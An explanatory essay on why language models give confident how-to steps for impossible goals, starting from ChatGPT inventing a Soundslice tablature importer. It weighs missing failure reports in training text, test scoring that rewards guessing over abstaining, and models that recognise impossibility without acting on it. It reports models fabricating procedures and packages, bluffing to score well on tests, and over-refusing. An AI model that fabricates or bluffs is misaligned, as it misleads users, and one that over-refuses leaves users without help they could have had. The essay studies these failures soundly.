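# Missing Text About Impossibility and Language Models' False How-To Answers

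## What a false how-to answer is, and why missing text is suspected

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give step-by-step instructions for things that nobody can do. Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit, encountered a case in 2025. Its error logs had begun to show uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, guitar music written in plain text with one row of characters per string. The site's scanner could not read them. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025), Adrian Holovaty, one of the site's developers, describes being puzzled for weeks before trying ChatGPT and seeing it tell people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played. The site had no such import function and had never advertised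 one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*.

Soundslice considered putting disclaimers all over the product but decided to write the importer instead. It now publishes its own instructions: choose "New slice", then "Start with a notation file", then "ASCII tab", and paste. The result is rough because the importer treats every note as a quarter note and assumes C major and 4/4 time. But the advice, which could not have worked at the start of 2025, now more or less works.

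ChatGPT gave those users a false how-to answer, which is a set of steps for a goal that no valid procedure can reach. Researchers usually call such answers "hallucinations", their word for plausible falsehoods from a language model. A false how-to answer differs from an ordinary mistake, which can be corrected without discarding the rest of the answer. If the import function had existed and ChatGPT had named the wrong menu, anyone who knew the site could have corrected the menu. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) propose a similar test for computer code: could a perfect debugger fix the answer without changing what it is grounded in? A sorting routine with a wrong boundary passes because the algorithm is real, while code that loads an invented module fails because it can't be repaired without replacing the module.

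The test is less clear when a model picks a real function that does the wrong job. Dasu and colleagues call this an ordinary error if the function could satisfy some interpretation of the request, and a hallucination if the model claims behavior that the function lacks. By that rule, sending users to Soundslice's real scanner and claiming that it read tablature would also have been a false how-to answer.

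### Kinds of impossible request

A request is structurally impossible when logic, mathematics or the rules of a formal system make it impossible. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) gives the example of computing cot(−540°). The cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, and the sine of −540° is zero, so the expression has no value. Models still return answers such as 0, which no later invention or publication will make correct.

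The Soundslice importer was a case of nonexistence, where the request depends on a package, feature or setting that does not exist, though it could. Software offers endless examples. Dasu and colleagues asked models to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a made-up name for a JavaScript package. Somebody could publish a package under that name tomorrow, and an attacker who did so would reach every developer who had trusted a model's install command. (Across their whole set of unsatisfiable requests, which mixes nonexistent things with theoretical impossibilities, models fabricated an answer 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time.)

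A task is infeasible when the model lacks the tools or access to do it. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built such tasks by taking ones that AI agents (models that call outside software) had already completed and removing the tools that every successful run had used. The simplest example is a payment task without the payment tool. They instructed each model to judge feasibility first and stop if it lacked something essential, but even GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, wrongly carried on in 23.5% of cases. Whether a task is infeasible depends on the set-up. Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, listed "Book a flight for me next month" as infeasible, which is correct for a model that only takes in and produces text, but the task may be feasible for an agent with a browser and payment details.

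This group excludes questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, though the failure can look the same to a user. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A blind guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while steps for using an import function that doesn't exist can't work. It therefore takes some argument to apply findings about guessing on factual questions to impossible requests.

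### How training shapes an answer

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a corpus, a very large body of text, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure aims to minimize a loss, which is the average of −log q over the texts in the corpus, where q is the probability the model gives to a text. The average includes only texts that somebody wrote, so failed attempts that nobody recorded don't contribute to it.

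Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers. Developers typically train the model on example requests with good replies, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as shifting probability among replies the base model could already produce, because a penalty keeps the tuned model close to the base model. If that is right, a reply such as "that site cannot import tablature" needs some probability after pretraining before reinforcement learning can make it much more likely. The example replies also matter, because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, tuning a model only on tasks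 it can do teaches it to attempt everything.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it states or implies match how often its claims are true. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions where it is 80% confident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuitive reason why pretraining should push models toward calibration. If a model puts 70% probability on its top answer to each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers. A long training run should make such an easy improvement.

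Most of the evidence indicates that tuning worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families and found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but that reinforcement-learning tuning systematically disrupted this calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing the same change in GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that tuning hurts calibration, but it cites OpenAI for this, so Nakkiran and colleagues' tests on other model families are more useful confirmation. All of these measurements used questions that have correct answers, so they do not show how a base model behaves when a question has none.

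Calibration is always relative to some set of cases, and in pretraining that set is the corpus. The mathematical framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024 is an extreme case. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that framework is whatever the source of documents can contain, with no separate notion of truth. A model can therefore meet this standard and still mislead people.

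Suppose users try to import tablature into 100 music programs, and it works in 40 and fails in 60. Someone writes up the steps for each of the 40, but people write that the program cannot do it for only 6 of the 60. The corpus now holds 46 pages on the subject, and 40 of them, or 87%, give steps. A model that cannot tell the programs apart and assigns 87% probability to giving steps is perfectly calibrated to the corpus, because 87% of further pages produced in the same way would give steps. But if a user asks about one of the 100 programs at random, working steps exist only 40% of the time.

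Pretraining would also penalize a model that predicted the true success rate. On these 46 pages, a model that predicts success with 87% probability has an average loss of about 0.39 (using natural logarithms), while one that predicts the true 40% has a loss of about 0.86. The size of the distortion depends on the rates at which people record successes and failures. Here they were ten times as likely to record a success as a failure, so the odds of success in the corpus are 20 to 3, ten times the true odds of 2 to 3.

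A careful reader of the same corpus could do better by inferring that a program with no page is one of the 54 unrecorded failures, since people wrote up every success. A missing page is conclusive evidence in this example and often decent evidence in real life. A model may pick up some of this indirectly, such as by learning that popular products document their main features. But no part of the pretraining loss trains it to predict a page that does not exist.

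The right response to an impossible request is to abstain, which means declining to give the requested answer and includes saying that none exists. Researchers classify replies differently. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, gives credit for pointing out a problem in the question as well as for "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, treats a reply that declines and then ventures an answer anyway as partial abstention. Dasu and colleagues would count a reply that calls a programming task impossible and then supplies the code as a hallucination. Because studies can classify the same reply differently, their abstention rates are hard to compare directly. Over-refusal, which means declining requests that a model could have met, also needs watching, since a model that declined everything would never produce a false how-to answer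 but would over-refuse constantly.

### The suspicion and its rivals

Missing text is suspected because real corpora may resemble the invented one. Somebody who gets a procedure to work may write a guide, but somebody who fails usually gives up without writing about it. Hardly anyone writes about a menu item that never existed. This gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called reporting bias. Here it would leave a model with many examples of "how do I do X?" followed by steps and few followed by "you can't". A model that has learned this pattern well would supply steps by default, even when asked how to use an import function on a site that has none.

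This explanation is plausible, but there are reasons for caution even before considering experiments. People do write impossibility statements, which say that a goal cannot be achieved or that a named thing does not exist. Soundslice's help page *Importing from other formats* has several, including "Soundslice doesn't yet have a MIDI importer" (MIDI is a common digital music format), though instructions for a workaround follow immediately. Mathematics textbooks state that division by zero is undefined, and that one rule covers endless cases, whereas nobody could list every package that does not exist. The explanation fits infeasible tasks least well, because whether an agent has a payment tool depends on the session, and no corpus could have recorded that in advance.

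Two other explanations compete with missing text. One is that models are rewarded for answering. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so models that guess score higher. The other is that models recognize impossibility but do not act on it. Du and Hu report an internal signal that separates possible from impossible math and code requests before the model starts its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) makes a similar claim about reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

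The Soundslice case fits all three explanations. ChatGPT's training data may have included many guides to importing tablature into other programs, but no statement that Soundslice couldn't do it. Post-training may have favored a confident, helpful-looking reply. Or the model may have had some internal sign that the feature was doubtful, without any effect on what it wrote. Telling the explanations apart requires observations that would differ depending on which is right. The table lists what one would expect to see under each explanation if it were the whole cause.

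| Observation | Missing text | Rewards for answering | Recognition without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models compared with their post-trained versions | False steps are already common in base models | False steps become more common during post-training | No firm expectation |
| Impossibilities that many texts state, compared with ones that few texts state | Far fewer false steps for the well-documented ones | Little difference, if the scoring treats both alike | Little difference among requests that the model recognizes as impossible |
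| The model's internal state before it answers | Possible and impossible requests look alike | No firm expectation | The two look different, and altering the signal changes the answer |
| New scoring that gives credit for abstention, with the same corpus | Little change | A clear drop in false steps | A drop only if training links the signal to the answer |
| More impossibility statements in the pretraining corpus, with the same scoring | A clear drop in false steps | Little change | Little change |

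The causes could easily work together. A skewed corpus might make giving steps the default, and rewards might then reinforce it. The last two rows are also hard to separate. Researchers can seldom afford to pretrain a large model twice, so they tend to add their examples of impossible requests during post-training. Those examples both give the model new text about impossibility and train it to abstain, so if false how-to answers then become rarer, either change could be responsible.

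## The case that missing text about failure causes them

The missing-text explanation depends on two claims: that people record procedures that work more often than they record that something can't be done, and that a model learns during pretraining what usually follows a how-to question. If both are true, the model learns that steps usually follow, and it will tend to give steps even when none work. The explanation also depends on the model having no other way to tell whether a goal is achievable. If it had one, it might give steps only for achievable goals, even if its corpus rarely said that something was impossible.

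An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people might ask about 1,000 goals, of which 600 are reachable and 400 are not. If people write instructions for half of the reachable goals and impossibility statements for 2% of the unreachable ones, the corpus holds 300 sets of instructions and 8 impossibility statements. About 97% of its answers are then instructions, although only 60% of the goals are reachable.

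As with the 100 music programs, the distortion comes entirely from the gap between the two recording rates, here 50% and 2%. Collecting more text at the same rates would not help. Ten times as many goals would yield 3,000 procedures and 80 impossibility statements, and the share of steps would still be 97%. (Someone who knew both rates could reweight the pages to recover the true figure, but for a real corpus they would first have to estimate the rates.)

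Users could fare worse than the 60% suggests, because people who find a page of instructions may never ask a chatbot. In the example, 692 goals have no page, and 392 of them (57%) are unreachable. If users asked only about those 692 goals, and a model gave steps 97% of the time whether or not the goal was reachable, about 55% of its replies would be false how-to answers.

### Why people leave things out

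The term "reporting bias" comes from work on programs that gather general knowledge by reading. Many of these programs assumed that the more often a claim appeared in text, the more likely it was to be true. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed how badly this assumption could fail. One program, Knext, found 934,721 instances of the claim that people have eyes, but only 1,568 of the claim that they have spleens. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed".

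Their counts for outcomes are closer to the how-to case. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. If a typical race had ten runners, nine of whom lost, this ratio of about six to one would mean that writers were 57 times as likely to mention a given win as a given loss. The estimate is crude, since a runner who loses may write "came fourth" instead, but it shows that an imbalance as large as the one in the 1,000-goal example is plausible.

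However, the bias sometimes favors failure. Gordon and Van Durme found "was late" 368,922 times and "was on time" only 23,997 times. People expect punctuality, so they are more likely to mention lateness. People also write a great deal on support forums about things going wrong. The race counts alone therefore don't show that failed procedures are missing from the web.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for reporting bias. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore leave out what others already know or can easily infer. The second reason is that people prefer to write about things that interest their readers.

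The maxim of quantity predicts that people will rarely state obvious impossibilities but will mention ones that would surprise the reader. Two of the facts that Gordon and Van Durme list as going unstated are that people can't fly like birds or walk through walls. By contrast, Soundslice tells users on its help page that it has no MIDI importer, presumably because many of them would expect one. So Grice's account gives some reason to expect a written warning where many people try something and fail. It better supports the missing-text explanation for goals that hardly anyone has considered, such as installing a package whose name a researcher has just made up, because nobody has an expectation about that package for a writer to correct.

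Another reason to expect an imbalance is that impossibility is harder to prove than possibility. A single success proves that a goal is reachable, and the person who succeeded can write down how, but a failed attempt proves much less. Someone who looks for an import function and doesn't find it may have missed a menu, used the wrong version of the program or lacked a paid account. They can honestly report that they couldn't get it to work, but that is not an impossibility statement. Usually only someone who knows the whole system, such as its developer, can say that no procedure exists. Forums can therefore contain many reports of failure but few impossibility statements.

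### Counting instructions and impossibility statements

How-to text makes up a small but substantial part of the web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 page formats. A large Llama model labeled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model trained on those labels classified the whole corpus. The tutorial category, which includes recipes, do-it-yourself instructions and WikiHow pages, accounts for 3.6% of tokens, or about 7 billion. This understates the total amount of how-to text, because a company's guides to its own products count as customer support.

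Developers often filter a web corpus before training on it, which changes these proportions. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favors pages with educational value, raises the share of tutorials to 6.7%. Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mixture of formats that would most improve small models on MMLU (a test of broad knowledge) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). Tutorials make up about a fifth of the mixture they found. The table shows how the share of tokens changes for tutorials and for the formats where one might look for impossibility statements.

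| Page format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | Mixture for both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Technical documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| FAQ pages | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In the cleaned corpus, tutorials contain about 1.4 times as many tokens as the last four formats combined, and in the optimized mixture they contain more than five times as many. Selecting data to raise benchmark scores could therefore increase an imbalance that writers had already created.

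The 20.3% share of tutorials comes from an exercise with models of at most a billion parameters, and it mostly reflects the choice to optimize for HellaSwag. When Wettig and colleagues optimized for MMLU alone, the share was 5.3%. Developers of large commercial models may use different mixtures. More importantly, a page's format doesn't determine whether it describes a success. A tutorial can warn readers that a shortcut is impossible, and many forum answers consist of steps. These figures show that models process a great deal of how-to text, but they don't show how rarely the same corpus includes statements that something can't be done.

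Counts of negation don't settle this either, but they do rule out one simple version of the argument, that negation is rare in text. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) suggested that language models may handle negation badly because people prefer affirmative sentences, which would leave negative ones underrepresented in training text. But *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki, 2024) cites earlier counts that found negation in 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general English corpora, including reviews, conversations, Wikipedia and books.

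Most of those negative sentences have nothing to do with impossibility, though. For example, "I didn't like the ending" contains a negation but doesn't describe anything as impossible. Some statements of impossibility, such as "division by zero is undefined", contain no separate word for "not". A model's training text could contain billions of negative sentences but very few that tell someone who wants to do X that X can't be done.

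A negative statement also helps only if the model takes account of the negation. Truong and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of" and checked whether they continued with something false, such as "medicine". Larger versions of GPT-Neo, an early family of open models, made this mistake more often than smaller ones. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the result is limited evidence about current models. It does show that a model can have a sentence in its training corpus without learning from it.

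The missing-text argument needs a count of statements that something is impossible, and a study of image captions offers a method. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched the captions in LAION, a huge collection of images and text from the web, for words that signal negation. They found such words in 0.8% of captions, but after checking a sample of 100 matches by hand, they estimated that only about 0.1% of all captions said that something was absent from the image. Because most of the matches were false alarms, a search for "cannot" or "not supported" would also need to be checked by hand.

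For how-to text, question-and-answer forums are probably the best place to begin. A researcher could use the format-labeled corpus that Wettig and colleagues have released to find threads that open with a how-to question, then sort the answers into steps, impossibility statements and workarounds. Workarounds need their own category because a writer often says that something can't be done and then explains how to get something similar, as on Soundslice's help page. Reading a random sample of threads would also catch statements that a keyword search would miss, such as "that's on our wish list".

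The sample would have to be large. If impossibility statements made up 2.6% of answers, as in the 1,000-goal example, 100 threads would contain only two or three. A sample of 2,000 threads would contain about 52, enough to estimate the share to within roughly 0.7 percentage points.

Even this would yield only counts, like the 300 procedures and 8 impossibility statements, and not the rates at which people record what works and what doesn't. A corpus might contain few impossibility statements simply because people seldom want impossible things. To estimate the rates, a researcher would need a list of goals they already knew to be possible or impossible. For example, they could test 50 music programs for the same 20 features, then search the corpus for pages about each of the 1,000 combinations. The results would test the claim that people record what works more often than what doesn't. The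 rates might well differ between music software, where documentation can be thin, and a popular programming library.

### Whether models repeat the proportions in their text

The second claim in the argument is that models learn what usually follows a how-to question. Models do learn from frequencies in pretraining, but their beliefs about the world don't necessarily match the counts in their corpus. Researchers have examined this most closely with the colors of everyday objects.

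Nobody needs to be told that bananas are typically yellow, and in the Google Books corpus "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) compared people's ratings of the usual colors of 521 objects with the predictions of language models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The models' predictions followed the distorted proportions in text more closely than they followed human perception, as we would expect if the missing-text explanation were right.

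A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger models and got a different result. Choosing each object's most common color in the Google Books counts gave the right answer for 36.3% of objects. The largest version of Google's PaLM, after seeing five examples, was right for 64.9%. For objects with a single typical color, where reporting bias should cause the most errors, GPT-3 was right for 82.3% and the book counts for 43.9%. As the models grew, their predictions came to match human judgments better than they matched the counts.

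Liu and colleagues note that books differ from the models' training data, and that longer passages may state colors in ways that counts of two- or three-word phrases miss. Still, their result seriously weakens any simple argument from how often a phrase appears to what a model believes. A large model can apparently combine scattered clues to recover a fact that the most common phrases obscure.

Scale doesn't always help, however. Kamath and colleagues had models that match images with captions choose among four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red", only one of which was true. OpenCLIP models trained on LAION scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the "not". Larger models and more data helped only slightly. The missing text was fairly easy to write. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to include negations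 in their captions, 52 of 100 captions contained one, compared with 2 of 100 under the instructions for an older dataset.

The difference may come from the rest of the corpus, although the comparison is loose because these are different kinds of model. Text mentions bananas in many ways, and many of those mentions contain clues to their color. LAION's captions contained very little from which the models could learn how "not" changes a description of an image.

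If this is the right way to reconcile the results, missing text should do more harm in cases of nonexistence than in cases of structural impossibility. A model can work out that cot(−540°) has no value from rules that appear in many textbooks, even if no page mentions that particular expression. But if no page says whether Soundslice could import tablature in early 2025, hardly any other text would help the model determine the answer. It could learn that many music programs import tablature and that Soundslice is a music program, but both facts would make the wrong answer more likely.

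### The same argument about science

Missing failures are better documented in science, where publication bias means that a study's result affects its chance of being published. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that language models inherit this bias. On this view, a model that learns mostly from papers reporting positive results will treat most experiments as likely to succeed and misjudge which lines of research are promising.

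There is strong evidence that the literature is skewed toward positive results. Lee cites a survey of more than 4,600 papers in which the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites a study of a set of publicly funded experiments, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. The most useful comparison here is between standard papers and registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish whatever the result. In psychology, 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports.

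These two figures allow a rough estimate of the recording ratio. The odds of a positive result are 24 to 1 in the standard papers and about 0.8 to 1 in the registered reports. If both groups had tested equally promising hypotheses, a positive result would have been about 30 times as likely as a negative one to reach a standard journal, compared with 25 times in the 1,000-goal example. This estimate probably overstates the effect of missing papers alone, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, and because flexible analysis can turn a negative result into a positive one without anybody suppressing a paper.

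Lee argues that models absorb the skew and proposes two experiments to test this, but reports no results. In one, researchers would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, such as the drug, the disease and the design, and ask for each trial's probability of success. In the other, they would supply different sets of earlier trials as context: only successes, only failures, both, or both with an analysis of why the failures failed. Lee predicts that showing a model only successes would make its forecasts worse than showing it no earlier trials.

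The first experiment would need some changes to test the claim. Lee expects models to assign "higher success probabilities" to trials that failed, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give many trials that later fail a decent chance of success. Lee also proposes a standard score (the area under the ROC curve) that depends only on how well a model ranks the trials. Adding ten points to every forecast would leave that score unchanged, so it can't detect forecasts that are too high overall. A simpler test would compare the average forecast with the proportion of trials that succeeded. The trials should also have reported their results after the model's training data ends, since otherwise the outcomes may be in that data.

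Lee also proposes a more promising test. If publication bias causes the error, models should be more overconfident in fields whose journals publish fewer of their negative results. Finding that pattern across many medical fields would be better evidence than finding that models are optimistic overall, because post-training could also explain overall optimism.

Two more recent tests are relevant, though neither has models predict the results of real experiments. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 invented scenarios, such as a person taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. They report that 14 of the 16 models were optimistic. But their score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, which treats success and failure alike. A model that answers 60% to both questions scores +20 and counts as optimistic, while one that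 answers 90% for success and 10% for failure scores zero, even if success is unlikely. A positive score may therefore show only that a model overrates whichever outcome it is asked about, not that it favors success.

The same scores are weak evidence against a cause in the corpus. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their post-trained versions. Six of the base models scored above zero and five below. A skew common to all web text might have pushed them in one direction. Post-training then lowered the scores of all five Qwen models and raised those of all four Llama models. Developers' choices after pretraining therefore seem to change the score a great deal, whatever it measures.

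The second test concerns the design of experiments. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They asked 12 models whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. With ordinary instructions, the models called 74.0% of the weak proposals sound, where "weak" was based on the conference reviewers' scores. Those reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, but the figure was still 64.8% for a subset of proposals that experts had judged without seeing any results.

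When Ho and colleagues gave the models a stricter instruction, to assume that a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong, the models approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals. But they also recognized just 36.2% of the strong ones, down from 91.8%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The instruction changed the models' default answer without making them much better at telling strong proposals from weak ones.

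A sound experiment can easily produce a negative result, so this doesn't test Lee's claim directly. It does resemble the how-to case, because the models usually approved what the user showed them. Missing text doesn't obviously explain this, since reviews of ICLR papers are public and many of them criticize weak designs. But those reviews are a tiny part of any web corpus, and the models may still have learned from published papers that experimental plans are usually sound.

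### What silence could tell a model

The main objection to the missing-text explanation is that a lack of instructions can be evidence that something is impossible, as it was for the music programs with no page. A model that made this inference would not need many statements that things are impossible.

The more thoroughly people document what works, the stronger the evidence a missing page gives that a goal is unreachable. In the 1,000-goal example, 40% of all goals are unreachable, compared with 57% of the goals that have no page, so a missing page is only weak evidence. If writers covered 95% of the reachable goals instead of half, only 30 reachable goals would lack a page, and 93% of the undocumented goals would be unreachable. If writers covered only 5%, that figure would be 41%, and a missing page would be almost no evidence. So the objection is strong for something like the main features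 of a popular programming language, but weak for an obscure setting in a program with few users.

Even where missing text is informative, a model may not be able to use it. A person can search for a page and find nothing, but a model without a search tool can't search its training text, and pretraining never directly rewards it for predicting that a page doesn't exist. The model might still have some internal sign that a feature is unfamiliar. The explanation based on recognition without action covers whether models have such signs and whether their answers depend on them.

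Defenders of the missing-text explanation can also reply that asking how to do something suggests that it can be done, which counts against treating silence as evidence that it can't. Gordon and Van Durme point out that sentences carry presuppositions, beliefs that a speaker expects the listener to share. "Both my legs hurt" conveys that people normally have two legs. Similarly, "How do I import tablature into Soundslice?" presupposes that this can be done. In most text this kind of presupposition is probably correct, because people tend to ask about features they have seen or heard of. A model that has learned this would treat the question as evidence that the task is possible.

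This evidence could easily cancel out the evidence from silence. Suppose people are twice as likely to ask how to reach a goal if it is reachable. In the example, learning that somebody had asked about an undocumented goal would lower the chance that it was unreachable from 57% to just under 40%, about what it was before considering the silence. A model that reasoned this way would have no particular reason to be suspicious. But it would be wrong about its users if they mostly asked chatbots about things they had already failed to find.

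The reply makes an easily testable prediction. "Can Soundslice import tablature?" doesn't presuppose that it can, while the how-to version does. If the presupposition overrides a model's uncertainty, the model should invent fewer features when users ask whether something is possible than when they ask how to do it. If it invents them about equally often, the wording of the question can't explain much of the problem.

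Presupposition may not have played a part in the original Soundslice case. According to Holovaty, ChatGPT itself told people to go to Soundslice, so some of them may have asked only how to hear their tablature played. That question has a good answer, because other programs can play tablature and have pages describing the feature. If ChatGPT had given much weight to the absence of such a page for Soundslice, it should have recommended one of those programs instead.

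## The case that rewards for answering cause them

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models would produce falsehoods even if their training text contained none. They prove that a pretrained model which predicts text well will inevitably make certain errors. They also argue, based on incentives and a survey of popular tests, that grading then gives models no reason to stop guessing. This second claim matters more for false how-to answers.

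### Why an error-free corpus still produces errors

The theorem links writing to judging. Imagine a quiz in which each item shows a question and a reply, and the task is to say whether the reply is valid. Half of the items come from the training distribution, meaning the source of which the corpus is a sample, and Kalai and colleagues assume that everything in it is valid. The other half pair a question with a random wrong reply. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every reply a probability. It marks a reply valid if the probability is above a threshold and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly on the quiz must also make errors when it writes:

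G ≥ 2M − v/e − δ

- G is the generation error rate, the probability that a reply the model produces is an error.
- M is the misclassification rate, the share of quiz items that the model marks wrongly.
- v is the largest number of valid replies that any question has.
- e is the smallest number of plausible but wrong replies that any question has. The threshold is 1/e.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's own replies are above the threshold and how often replies from the training distribution are.

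The proof covers the two ways to get an item wrong. If the model marks a wrong reply as valid, it gives that reply a probability above 1/e. The reply makes up at most 1/(2e) of the quiz items for that question, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the quiz. If the model marks valid replies as invalid, it gives each of them a probability of 1/e or less. But a calibrated model has to put as much total probability on replies at or below that threshold as the training distribution does. At most v valid replies can receive that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

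Birthdays of people who don't appear in the corpus are an extreme case. If the training distribution always gives a date, a calibrated model with no information about a person spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date invalid and gets half the quiz wrong. With v = 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

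A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know" or by reciting documents from its corpus. Either would make it bad at predicting new text, the ability pretraining selects for. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, their measure of miscalibration, equals the slope of the pretraining loss as one scales the above-threshold probabilities up or down, so training should push δ toward zero. Under these conditions, a base model that never erred would have to be badly calibrated.

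### Facts that appear only once

A corpus contains evidence about how much it leaves out. Alan Turing devised an estimate of the chance that the next item in a sample will be new, which is simply the share of items seen exactly once so far. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to language models. They showed that a calibrated model should hallucinate at a rate close to or above the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Their version had no questions and no way to abstain. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 and proved that, with at least 99% probability,

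G ≥ s − 2/e − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by N. If s were 20% in a corpus of a billion birthday examples, a calibrated model would get at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 12 percentage points and the lower bound drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

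This result is about arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts, such as arithmetic, or on facts that tend to appear more than once. Models still get systematic facts wrong, but Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor models. For example, when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

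Pretraining should therefore cause more errors about nonexistent features than about structural impossibilities like cot(−540°). The same pattern would follow from the missing-text explanation for different reasons, so finding it would not favor either explanation over the other.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result about one-off facts assumes that every question has a correct answer other than "I don't know". A question about how to reach an impossible goal has no such answer, so the result doesn't cover it. The general bound still applies, because saying that the goal is impossible can be the valid reply.

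Suppose half of all music programs import tablature and half don't. The corpus has a correct answer to every question about them, with the same steps for every program that does and "it can't do that" for the rest. A model that can't tell the programs apart and can give only these two replies will be wrong half the time whatever it does. Its errors will all be false how-to answers if it always gives steps, and all over-refusals if it always says the program can't do it. The theorem constrains the total error rate but not how the errors divide between these two kinds.

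A calibrated model would split its replies in the same proportions as the corpus, which here means half and half. If writers had left most of the failures out of the corpus, the model would nearly always give steps. So the theorem explains why there are errors, but not why they would lean toward giving steps. A skewed corpus could cause that lean, and so could a scoring rule that favors answers.

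### Why guessing pays

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model takes such a test with 100 questions. It knows 60 of the answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it averages 68 points and 32 errors, and a leaderboard that reports accuracy will rank it higher. Even a blind guess at a birthday has a small positive expected score. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answers, abstaining never gives the best expected score under this kind of grading.

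They then looked at how influential tests were graded in mid-2025. They took eight tests from two general leaderboards and added SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. (Kalai and colleagues add that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which makes bluffing more attractive still.)

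Some tests, such as AbstentionBench, give credit for abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the many that penalize it. They would rather change the main tests by deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance.

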